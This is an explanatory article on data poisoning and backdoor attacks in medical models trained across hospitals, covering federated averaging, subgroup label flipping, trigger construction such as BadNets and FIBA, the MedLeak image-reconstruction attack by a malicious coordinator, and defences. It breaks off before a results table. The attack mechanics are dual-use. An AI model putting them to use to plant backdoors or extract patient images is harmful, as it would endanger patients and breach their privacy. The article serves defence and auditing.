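# Data poisoning in medical AI trained across institutions

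## What data poisoning is and how hospitals train models together

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or labels so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. The first known attack, in 2006, misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Its examples from outside the laboratory are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which all kept learning from whatever the public sent in; none comes from a hospital. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes eight attack scenarios for health care, which it presents as projections, not documented incidents. The evidence about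 medical models comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own data and measure the result.

### Learning from labelled X-rays

Many diagnostic models are built through supervised training. Developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a program that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. For example, a model can be trained on chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no finding". The model is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It calculates a probability of pneumonia for each image in a batch. The training program then measures how far those probabilities are from the labels and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes, the developers freeze the parameters and test the model on images not used in training. One widely used dataset for this task contains 26,684 X-rays, of which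 6,012 show pneumonia, according to *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) helped label the dataset for a 2018 competition.

The training program cannot check a label against the patient. If an image of an infected lung is labeled "no finding", the program adjusts the model's parameters towards calling such lungs healthy, whether a tired radiologist or an attacker wrote the label.

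### Three ways to combine data

The most direct way for hospitals to train a model together is to pool their data. Every hospital sends copies of its records to one repository, and one team trains on all of them and can inspect each record. But pooling exposes the most patient data and requires every hospital to trust the central custodian, as *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Putting the I in AML*, a review of machine learning in leukaemia, adds that privacy rules, institutional governance and competition between hospitals make pooling hard to arrange.

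When hospitals release labelled images publicly, anyone can train a model on them together, without any agreement between the hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes the four big chest X-ray collections: MIMIC-CXR, with 377,110 images from a Boston hospital; CheXpert, with 224,316 from Stanford; PadChest, with 160,868 from a hospital in Spain; and ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health. Developers often merge them. Two of the models compared in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) had each trained on six public datasets. Whoever downloads such a collection takes its labels largely on trust. The radiology reports behind ChestX-ray14's labels, for example, are not public, so outsiders cannot check the labels against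 them.

In federated learning, each site (a hospital or other institution that contributes data or updates) keeps its data and sends model updates to a coordinator, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), a team at Google, introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, but hospitals also hold sensitive records that ought not to leave the building. Federated training can also improve accuracy. Malpetti and colleagues cite a federated model for classifying breast density whose accuracy was 6% higher than that of models from single institutions.

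### One federated round

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. The coordinator sends the parameters of the current shared model, $w_t$, to the sites.
2. Each site $k$ starts from those parameters and trains on its own $n_k$ records, for one pass or several. It arrives at parameters of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The site sends back its update, the change it has made: $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Some systems send the full parameters instead, which carries the same information.
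4. The coordinator combines the updates with an aggregation rule and so obtains the next shared model, $w_{t+1}$.

The rounds continue until the model stops improving or training reaches another preset limit. When a model is trained across phones, the coordinator picks a random fraction of them for each round. A hospital consortium is small, and Malpetti and colleagues describe every member as taking part in every round, so a dishonest member can influence the model each time.

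The most common aggregation rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) in their survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. It weights each site's update by the site's share of all the records:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the sites' full parameters. The two forms are equivalent because the weights add up to one.

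Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, so their updates have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their updates to a parameter that stands at 0.50 are +0.10, +0.20 and −0.40, the weighted sum is 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.08, and the parameter moves to 0.58. The smallest hospital sent the largest update, in the opposite direction to the others, but its low weight limited the effect. If it sends −4.00 instead, the sum becomes −0.28 and the parameter drops to 0.22. The hospital has then reversed the direction of the change with only a tenth of the records.

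The formula does not limit the size of an update. McMahan and colleagues knew that some clients might send corrupted updates but left the problem outside the scope of their paper. Later researchers designed other aggregation rules to reduce a single site's influence. The coordinator has few other defenses because it has no access to the records behind an update. In projects that use secure aggregation (a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates), it cannot see the individual updates either.

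### Four kinds of corruption

The crudest aim is to make the model worse for everybody. The attacker can flip labels indiscriminately, changing "pneumonia" to "no finding" and the reverse. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because it stops people from using the model at all. They note that label flipping may require poisoning a large share of the records, and that the damage usually shows in standard measures such as accuracy. A project that tests its model on correctly labeled records should therefore notice the damage before any patient is affected.

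Label changes aimed at one patient group are harder to notice. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) changed labels in the RSNA pneumonia images from "pneumonia" to "no finding" for patients of one sex, one age band or one combination of the two. They changed between 5% and 100% of the targeted group's pneumonia labels and no one else's. The trained models did worse on that group, but the researchers report that overall performance held up. A subgroup audit reveals the harm by measuring the model's errors separately for each patient group on trusted test labels.

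A backdoor is learned behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The trigger is a pattern, such as a small patch in an image or a particular set of missing values in a record. The attacker adds it to some training examples and labels them as the target class, so the model learns to associate the two. Gu and colleagues described the first attack of this kind in *BadNets* (2017), where a street-sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Testing the model on data without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor. The attack requires access at two separate times, because someone must add the trigger to the training data and later to the input when the model is in use.

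Model poisoning is the direct alteration of the update that a site sends in federated learning, with or without altered data. If the data is unaltered, an auditor who checked every X-ray at the hospital might find nothing wrong. Model poisoning differs from the other three types in its route, and a site can use it either to degrade the whole model or to plant a backdoor. When the attack becomes noticeable depends on which of these the attacker wants. Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, also separate it from data poisoning by route, because the attacker manipulates the gradients (the directions in which training moves the parameters) rather than labels or records.

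### Altered inputs and honest mistakes

An attacker can also leave training alone and alter an image on its way into the finished model, which security researchers call evasion. The changes are often too slight for a person to see, and they exploit weaknesses that a model has even when all of its training data were clean. Evasion is easy to confuse with a backdoor because both involve tampering with an image at the time of use, but a backdoor trigger has almost no effect on a model that never trained on it. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) added a trigger to chest X-rays and showed them to models trained on clean data, which put only 2.9% of the images in the attacker's class. A new model trained from scratch on clean data therefore lacks the backdoor, though it is still open to evasion. Further training of the backdoored model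 is less certain to remove the backdoor. In *BadNets*, the street-sign backdoor survived retraining for another task, and the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

Ordinary label error is harder to distinguish from poisoning because it is so common. The labels in the large public X-ray collections come mostly from software that reads radiology reports and often misinterprets negation. Rafferty and Rajan describe a lymphoma patient with a fever whose report ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The software labelled the X-ray "pneumonia". Labels drawn from written hospital records also contain errors. In *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, a physician checked 200 labels that a rule-based program had produced about the order of clinical events, and judged 40 of them wrong. Even careful experts may disagree on the right label. Fytas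 and colleagues had radiologists label the same cases once from the image alone and once from the report alone, and the choice of label set changed which models performed best.

A wrong label is weak evidence of an attack, and Kulkarni and colleagues argue that honest errors are common enough to hide deliberate ones. Honest errors can also follow a pattern. Software that misreads negation errs systematically, and clinicians' biases can concentrate mistakes in one patient group. Poisoning is defined by intent, which the labels don't record. In practice, an attacker who knows a project's checks can choose records that will pass them, whereas a mislabelling program makes the same mistakes whatever checks the project runs.

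### Three measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. It can make a model look better than it is when disease is uncommon. A model that labeled every patient in the RSNA dataset healthy would score 77%.

The miss rate, or false negative rate, catches that failure. It is the share of patients with the disease whom the model calls healthy:

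$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

Here $FN$ is the number of sick patients the model classifies as healthy, and $TP$ is the number it correctly classifies as sick. The useless model above has a miss rate of 100%.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the attacker's target class that the model assigns to that class. The invented counts below show how the three measures fit together. The test set has 1,000 X-rays, 200 with pneumonia and 800 without, and the attacker's target class is "no finding".

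| | Model trained on clean data | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients called healthy (of 800) | 744 | 745 |
| Pneumonia patients called sick (of 200) | 170 | 168 |
| **Clean accuracy** | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| **Miss rate** | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| The same 200 pneumonia images with the trigger added: called healthy | 31 | 194 |
| **Attack success rate** | 15.5% | 97.0% |

A team that ran only the ordinary test would see a difference of one image in a thousand and approve the model. The team could not run the tests in the last two rows because it does not have the trigger.

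The clean model misses about 15% of pneumonias even without the trigger, and each miss counts as a success for an attacker who wants "no finding", so its 15.5% attack success rate is no sign of a backdoor. An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model, which *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of attacks on federated training, calls the background rate. It also matters to leave out images already in the target class, because correct predictions on them would count as successes. With the 800 healthy patients included, the clean model's attack success rate would be more than 75%.

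With the same counts, an attack on one patient group can be hard to see in overall accuracy. Suppose 20 of the 200 pneumonia patients are under 20 years old, and a poisoned model misses 15 of them where the clean model missed 3. The miss rate in that group rises from 15% to 75%, but clean accuracy falls only from 91.4% to 90.2%, a drop that a team could easily attribute to chance.

Real experiments produce gaps as wide as the one in the table. Tamang trained small networks on PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, and poisoned 1% of the training images. Averaged over five runs, clean accuracy was 86.9% with poisoning and 86.6% without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The attack success rate rose from 2.9% to 98.9%. Clinical X-rays have much higher resolution, so the exact figures may not carry over. *Federated Art Chase* shows the same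 pattern in federated training on a non-medical image task. Backdoor success under FedAvg climbed steadily as the attack grew stronger, while final clean accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the unattacked model's.

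## Who is trusted with what in shared training

A team cannot test for a trigger it has never seen, so every shared project relies to some extent on the honesty of the people and organisations behind the model. Security engineers call this kind of reliance a trust assumption. If the team writes down its trust assumptions before training starts, it can see where one dishonest or careless party could change the model unnoticed by the others.

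### Listing the parties

The list starts from what each party can write to, meaning what it can add or change. Reading access matters for privacy, but somebody who can only view a dataset cannot poison it. Beside each entry go the project's assumption about the party and a check that could prove the assumption wrong. For a typical imaging project the list might look like this:

| Party | Can write to | What the project assumes | Possible check |
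|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging and records staff | Scans, patient details and clinical notes at the source | They record what happened | Compare a sample with the original files and access logs |
| Annotators | Labels | They are honest and competent | Second reader on a sample; comparison with laboratory or biopsy results |
| Site data team | Choice of cases, image conversion, split into training and test data | It follows the agreed protocol | Outsider repeats the selection from the source records |
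| Site administrators | Training software, the update, the reported number of records and test scores | They run the agreed program unaltered | Coordinator screens updates; protected hardware at the site |
| Coordinator | Shared model, aggregation rule, choice of final version | It combines updates as agreed and sends every site the same model | Sites compare the models they receive; protected hardware at the coordinator |
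| Suppliers of pretrained models and software | Starting parameters, draft labels, training code | Their product contains no backdoor | Code review; tests on trusted data; a fixed version with a checksum |

A check is of little use if the party under suspicion carries it out. If hospitals report their own test scores, for instance, the coordinator cannot use those scores to detect one that lies. Similarly, a checksum proves only that a file is the one the supplier published, so a backdoor the supplier put there would pass.

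A site administrator can do everything the site's technicians, annotators and data team can do, and can also alter the model update after training or overstate the number of records. FedAvg weights each site's update by its record count, so an inflated count increases the effect of a bad update.

The list should also state how many sites might be dishonest at once. Abtahi and colleagues assume one compromised institution among 20 to 50 in their federated scenario, but in a consortium of five, one bad site is a fifth of the membership. Most of their other attackers are insiders with routine access, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators, who add data as part of their jobs but have no access to the training code. Abtahi and colleagues also consider patients, whom a list of insiders leaves out. In that scenario, people book real appointments and describe scripted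 symptoms, which an AI scribe (a program that writes up the conversation) enters in the record.

### The list applied to real federations

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) project trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which used data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Forty-nine sites trained the model on their own data, 16 had contributed to a public collection that the project reused, and six supplied only test cases.

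Pati and colleagues call their federation "a collaborative network of trusted sites", and they authenticated the sites through personal communication. Encrypted connections protected updates in transit, and the coordinator, at the University of Pennsylvania, combined them inside protected hardware. The researchers name poisoned updates among the threats to federated learning, but judged these measures sufficient for their network. Encryption stops only outsiders, and the hardware constrained only the coordinator, so neither would have stopped a hospital that chose to send a bad update, and the aggregation rule was plain FedAvg.

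One hospital, Site 48, trained on labels that outlined tumours wrongly, apparently by mistake. Pati and colleagues identified the problem only after training had finished, when they looked for sites where the shared model scored unusually low. Site 48 had 46 cases, less than 1% of the total, and they think it was too small to do noticeable damage, though they do not know how much better the model would have been without those labels. This is mildly encouraging about honest mistakes in a large federation, but it is poor evidence of safety against an attacker, because Site 48 reported its low scores truthfully and an attacker could report false ones.

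The supplier row matters in FeTS because data from BraTS, a public brain tumour challenge, entered the project by three routes. The team trained the starting model on 231 BraTS cases and kept those cases in the federation as a separate contributor. It also gave hospitals three programs trained on BraTS data to draw draft outlines, which neuroradiologists then corrected. An error in BraTS could therefore have reached both the starting model and the labels used to improve it. The six test-only sites were a good safeguard against a dishonest training site, because no training site controlled their labels, but they protected less well against a BraTS error, because every participating site was told to start from the automatic outlines.

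*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) describes EXAM, a study of COVID-19 patients at 20 institutions. Its model predicted a patient's oxygen needs from a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory values. The label was the most intensive oxygen treatment the patient went on to receive, with death as the highest value. EXAM therefore did not have to trust annotators, but it relied more on records staff. False labels were probably also easier to catch, because a made-up ventilator treatment would contradict other entries in the same patient's record. The image part of the model had been pretrained on CheXpert, so EXAM also relied on the Stanford hospital that supplied those X-rays.

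The security section of the EXAM preprint deals with leaks of patient data. Flores and colleagues tested having each site send only the largest 25% of its weight changes, and found that the model performed about as well as when sites sent all of them. This may reduce what an eavesdropper learns, but it doesn't stop a malicious site from choosing what to send.

EXAM's sites also varied widely in size. The supplement to the published version, *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021), lists 2,994 cases at the largest site and 24 at the smallest. The three largest held 53% of all cases. If a coordinator weights updates by case count, three such sites outweigh the other 17 together, so it is no longer enough to assume that most sites are honest. A coordinator also can't simply distrust sites that look odd, because patient populations can vary greatly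 between sites. According to the supplement, 4.9% of the patients at one site had tested positive for COVID-19, while at six sites all of them had.

Judging by two examples, newer projects have worked mostly on privacy and admission. The Personal Health Train, a federation of 12 hospitals in eight countries, trained a model to outline lung tumours. *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* (2025) describes its secure environment for averaging the models, which is meant to reduce data leakage. This environment addresses the coordinator row of the table. Open Health, a demonstration system described in *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* (2026), controls which organisations may join a federation and what each may do there. Its designers explicitly leave model poisoning and Byzantine aggregation out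 of scope. Admission control keeps out unapproved organisations, but a dishonest employee at an admitted hospital could still have the access needed to poison the model.

Some of the gaps are organisational and easy to close. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a 2026 review, recommends that a federation decide in advance who approves model updates and who responds to security problems, and that it keep training logs. Alruwaili and Moulahi also record a fingerprint of every update on a blockchain, so that no one can change the record unnoticed. Such a log can show which site sent an update, but not whether the update was bad.

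### Hypothetical attacks and the record of real ones

Abtahi and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to work out what attackers might do in health care. They built eight scenarios from 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, giving priority to studies that reported reproducible attacks, used realistic threat models or targeted the kinds of model that hospitals use. A collection chosen this way is good for showing that an attack is possible, but it gives little idea of how often attempts fail.

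| Scenario | Assumed attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model misses disease in chosen patient groups | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model recommends particular drugs | Insider who can submit feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
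| Federated pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | One compromised institution | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Fake patients plant scripted histories in records | Coordinated group | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation favours certain centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage gives certain groups lower priority | Insider with access to past crisis records | Over 1 year | Low |
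| Vendor's pretrained medical model carries a backdoor | State, vendor insider or competitor | Over 1 year | Medium |

None of the scenarios received a "high" rating, which Abtahi and colleagues reserve for direct support from studies relevant to health care. "Medium" means support from analogous studies in related fields, and "low" means extrapolation with significant uncertainty. The pneumonia scenario, for example, rests on *BadNets*, which tested attacks on street-sign recognition, another general attack paper, and an analysis of hospital workflow. Several scenarios also depend on the claim that 100 to 500 poisoned records are enough regardless of dataset size, which needs separate examination.

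The detection times deserve the least weight because they are expert judgements, not based on any experiment that measured how long a hospital takes to notice a poisoned model. They aren't absurd, though. Abtahi and colleagues point to a formula for kidney function that included the patient's race and delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022. Nobody had planted that error, and anyone could read the formula. A deliberate error inside a neural network would be harder to see, although a project that runs subgroup audits should find it much sooner than that.

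Abtahi and colleagues present no case in which someone maliciously poisoned a clinical model. Their precedent for the vendor scenario is SolarWinds, where attackers got into a software company's build process and reached thousands of organisations through its product. The attack shows that a supplier can be a practical route into well-defended institutions, but it altered ordinary software, not training data. The researchers state that the fake-patient scenario has no precedent. The lack of known cases should lower a project's estimate of the risk only somewhat, because a successful attack would look like the label errors and biases that medical models have anyway, and a hospital that suspected manipulation might have nowhere obvious to report it. Abtahi and colleagues ask regulators to develop frameworks for reporting such suspicions.

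### How secure aggregation hides a bad update

An update can reveal a lot about the records behind it, so secure aggregation is meant to keep the coordinator from seeing any single site's update. Every pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the coordinator adds up what it receives.

Hospitals A, B and C from the FedAvg example have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and updates of +0.10, +0.20 and −0.40. Each multiplies its update by its weight before masking. A and B share the mask 0.70, A and C share −0.25, and B and C share 0.40. The first-named hospital in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

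| Hospital | Weighted update | Masks | Coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.06 | +0.70 − 0.25 | +0.51 |
| B | +0.06 | −0.70 + 0.40 | −0.24 |
| C | −0.04 | +0.25 − 0.40 | −0.19 |
| **Sum** | **+0.08** | **0** | **+0.08** |

The coordinator gets the right total and learns nothing about any single hospital. Hospital A's masked value of +0.51 is unrelated to its real contribution of +0.06. Real systems draw masks from a huge range of whole numbers, so every masked value is equally likely. They also include a way to recover if a site drops out and leaves its masks uncancelled.

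If hospital C sends the malicious update of −4.00, its weighted value is −0.40 and its masked value is −0.55. The coordinator has no reason to find −0.55 more suspicious than −0.19, since both look like random numbers. The sum is −0.28, as it was without masks. The coordinator may notice that the new model performs badly, but it cannot tell which hospital was responsible. It also cannot use an aggregation rule that compares the sites' updates, such as the median, because it never receives them unmasked.

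Small consortia get less privacy from the method than large ones. In a consortium of three hospitals, A and B could together work out C's update by subtracting their own updates from the total.

### When the coordinator is the attacker

Secure aggregation can hide bad updates from the coordinator. Dropping it so that the coordinator can inspect every update is reasonable only if the coordinator can be trusted. An "honest-but-curious" coordinator follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, while a malicious one departs from the protocol. An honest-but-curious coordinator can reconstruct a few dozen training images from one site's update, but secure aggregation blocks this attack. *MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious coordinator can recover hundreds of images even with secure aggregation in place.

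The attack takes a single training round:

1. The coordinator adds two small layers to the front of the shared model before sending it out.
2. It sets the added layers differently for one target hospital and for all the others. The others' versions never respond to any image, so their updates are zero.
3. The sites mask and send their updates as usual. Because every other update is zero, the sum equals the target's update.
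4. The coordinator calculates the target's images from that sum.

The last step works because of how the attacker sets up the first added layer. Each of its $k$ units measures the average brightness of an image and responds only if the brightness exceeds the unit's threshold, and the thresholds rise from one unit to the next. An image whose brightness falls between two neighbouring thresholds therefore affects the gradient of one unit and not of the next. Subtracting the neighbours' gradients cancels every other image and leaves that one:

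$$x = \frac{g_w^{(l+1)} - g_w^{(l)}}{g_b^{(l+1)} - g_b^{(l)}}$$

Here $x$ is the patient's image, and $g_w^{(l)}$ and $g_b^{(l)}$ are the gradients for the weights and the threshold of unit $l$. The division removes a scaling factor that all the units share. If two images fall between the same pair of thresholds, the result is a mixture of both, so the attacker wants more units than the hospital has images.

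Shi and colleagues simulated five hospitals. From a batch of 100 chest X-rays at the target hospital, the attack recovered 95% in about six seconds, and the copies were visually indistinguishable from the originals. With 500 X-rays, it recovered 81% in under ten seconds. An adapted version recovered between 76% and 97% of medical abstracts, depending on their number and length. Raising the number of hospitals from five to 25 made no difference. To set the thresholds, the attacker needs images that resemble the hospital's, but these are easy to get from public X-ray collections.

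Sites can defend themselves by checking the model they receive. Shi and colleagues also suggest this, but warn that crafted parameters are hard to recognise in the first rounds, when parameters are random anyway. This difficulty seems less serious than it sounds, because the attack depends on sending different parameters to different hospitals. Sites could detect the difference in any round by comparing fingerprints of the file over a channel the coordinator doesn't run. A coordinator could respond by sending the same leaky layers to everyone, as in an earlier attack that Shi and colleagues describe, which recovered images without identifying the hospital they came from. Sites would then also have to check the model's architecture against the agreed one. This comparison is easiest for a project like FeTS, which starts from a known model.

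### What the other protections restore

Range proofs let the coordinator check a site's update in a limited way without seeing it. A range proof shows cryptographically that a hidden number lies between two limits. The site commits to its update in a form that it can't change later and nobody else can read, and then proves that the committed numbers are within bounds. If the project allows updates between −0.50 and +0.50, Hospital C can no longer send −4.00, but it can still send −0.50, which cuts the combined step from +0.08 to +0.07.

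Small pushes of this kind can add up over many rounds (FeTS ran 73), and an attacker can spread a backdoor over thousands of parameters that all stay within the limits. The project can't tighten the limits much, because honest hospitals with unusual patients send unusual updates. Range proofs also don't protect against a malicious coordinator. Shi and colleagues say their attack can break several secure aggregation protocols, including RoFL, which uses range proofs.

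Trusted hardware goes further by providing an enclave, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement of which program is running there, so a hospital can check the program before sending anything. An enclave can therefore inspect each update separately, reject the suspicious ones and release only the combined model. The coordinator's staff never see an individual update, and the project can use any aggregation rule. FeTS had the hardware for this but used it only to keep the updates confidential and protect the averaging from interference. If the same verified program also sends out the model, the coordinator has much less opportunity for an attack like MedLeak.

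An enclave will include a poisoned update in its average if its program does not detect it. Enclaves at the hospitals could prove that each site ran the agreed training program, which would rule out model poisoning through an altered program but not false labels in the training data. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and rely on the hardware having no exploitable flaw.

Differential privacy limits how much any one contributor can affect what others see. In the version for whole sites, each site shrinks its update to a maximum length $C$ if it is longer, and then adds random noise:

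$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

A larger $\sigma$ means more noise. The guarantee compares two runs of training, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in whether one site took part. For any set $S$ of possible results of the procedure $M$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the results look nearly the same with or without the site. If each hospital adds the noise during its own training, it can protect individual patients under the same definition.

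Secure aggregation and enclaves don't prevent leakage from the finished model. *医疗AI模型存在隐私风险* (赵, 2026), a news report on a study in *Nature*, describes how Moritz Knolle and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested whether an attacker could tell that a given person's data had been used to train a medical model. Across seven clinical datasets, they could identify the most exposed individuals almost without error. Patients with rare diseases and patients from ethnic minorities were at higher risk.

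Capping the size of each update also rules out the crudest poisoning attacks, if someone enforces the cap. But if each site is asked to shrink its own update, a malicious site can refuse, and under secure aggregation the coordinator can't see this unless the project adds range proofs or an enclave.

Even an enforced cap may not be enough. *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) simulated 20 sites, five of which reversed and doubled their updates. It measured the F1 score on the rarer class, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the cases with few false alarms. The score was 0.722 with no attack and 0.030 under attack with ordinary averaging. Differential privacy left it at 0.024. A rule that discards the highest and lowest values before averaging raised it to 0.393, but adding privacy noise to that rule cut it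 to 0.119, because the noise makes honest and malicious values harder to tell apart.

The study is small and used synthetic data, so its exact figures are of little use to a hospital. The conflict between noise and outlier detection is still plausible on general grounds, and a project that wants both should test them together. Nayak's privacy estimate assumes that each site has a one-in-twenty chance of joining a round, but in the simulation all 20 sites train in every round, as hospitals in a consortium usually do. With full participation, the same formula gives a privacy loss 20 times as large.

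For a small consortium, an enclave that runs an inspection program looks like the most promising of these options, because it is the only one that can examine individual updates without showing them to the coordinator. If the hardware is unavailable, the members have to choose between visible updates, which help expose a dishonest hospital, and secure aggregation, which hides each hospital's updates from a dishonest coordinator, depending on which threat they fear more.

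### Whether privacy law prevents inspection

Abtahi and colleagues argue that attackers benefit from privacy laws such as HIPAA, the US law on health information, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. In their main example, 300 people pose as patients and tell coordinated stories. To spot or prove the attack, a hospital would have to compare records across patients, and both laws restrict that kind of analysis.

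The claim is weaker than the word "paradox" suggests. Abtahi and colleagues say in the same article that both laws allow data processing for health-care operations and legitimate security interests. Hospitals must set up a formal monitoring protocol, document why they need it, and avoid singling out patients in discriminatory ways. Abtahi and colleagues describe these requirements as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", and add that their reading is not legal advice. They also cite the GDPR's limits on automated analysis with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Leaving a doubtful record out of a training set would not normally have such an effect, although flagging a patient for suspected fraud might.

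Institutional caution seems to restrict the inspection and sharing of data at least as much as the law does. Abtahi and colleagues say that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for anomalies because of compliance risk. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026) finds that perceived risk and a limited understanding of the alternatives lead academic medical centres to adopt "over-restrictive" data-sharing policies. FeTS worked across six continents and many legal systems but was still able to examine a small sample of Site 48's data and gather 332 test cases in one place.

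If a coordinator first asks to see a hospital's records after finding a suspicious update, it may need a new agreement and a new ethics approval while the model stays in use. A consortium can avoid much of this if its original agreement lists poisoning checks as a purpose and states who may examine records, at which site, and what finding allows them to start. Often the hospital's own staff can examine the records with an outside reviewer present, so that no records leave the hospital.

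The European Union will soon face these choices on a much larger scale. Its European Health Data Space is meant to connect the health data systems of 27 member states, and the European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures that put it into operation. Abtahi and colleagues want those measures to require aggregation rules that withstand bad updates and security certification of vendors. They warn that without such rules, three to five compromised member states could together poison a shared model, and that privacy protections could, by their own estimate, delay detection by 12 to 24 months.

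## How a hidden trigger is planted in medical images and records

An attacker plants a backdoor by making sure that every training image with a certain mark has the same label. The training program can then fit those images by making the model respond to the mark, which is much simpler to recognise than a disease. The clean images never contradict this response, because the mark does not appear in them.

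### The basic construction

Most later attacks build on the construction in *BadNets*, in which the attacker adds a small patch to a fraction of the training images and gives them the target label. In the notation of Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, the training program looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a clean part plus a triggered part:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L(f_\theta(x),\,y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L(f_\theta(B(x)),\,\eta(y))$$

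$D_c$ holds the clean examples and $D_p$ the examples the attacker has altered. $B(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $\eta(y)$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's answer $f_\theta$ is from the label. The program treats all examples alike and adds up their losses.

A small number of poisoned images can account for much of a model's training loss. Suppose 20 of 1,000 X-rays carry a patch and a false label. A model that ignores the patch might give the recorded label a probability of 95% on each clean image and 5% on each poisoned one. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so each clean image contributes about 0.05 and each poisoned image about 3.0. The 20 poisoned images then contribute about 60 of a total of 110, more than half of the remaining loss. The model could remove this loss by memorising each of the 20 images,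 but learning a single response to the patch fits them all.

The handwritten-digit experiment in *BadNets* shows that a model can learn a hidden trigger with little effect on its accuracy on clean images. The researchers put the trigger in a corner that was dark in every clean image and tried all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the models gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of the triggered digits. In a street-sign model that used a sticker as the trigger, the researchers found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, while the other neurons responded as before. They had trained this model on images with stickers added digitally, but it also misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. This shows that a trigger can be a physical object,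 although the result comes from a single photograph.

An attacker can sometimes plant a trigger without using false labels. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a large photo collection and left the labels alone. A model trained on the collection was then more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if a hat was added to it. A reviewer who checked every label against its picture would have found that the poisoned pictures were labelled correctly.

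### Triggers spread across a whole image

Tamang found with PneumoniaMNIST that the patch construction also works on chest X-rays. It is less suited to models that outline organs or tumours, because these models label every pixel and the patch overwrites some of the pixels they have to label. In *FIBA*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this by spreading the trigger thinly over the whole image.

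Any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. People recognise shapes mostly from the phases. To plant the trigger, Feng and colleagues blended the coarse-wave amplitudes of an unrelated photograph into the medical image and left all the phases unchanged. The image's shading changes slightly, but the outlines of the organs stay where they were.

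They tested the method on three tasks and compared it with a white patch:

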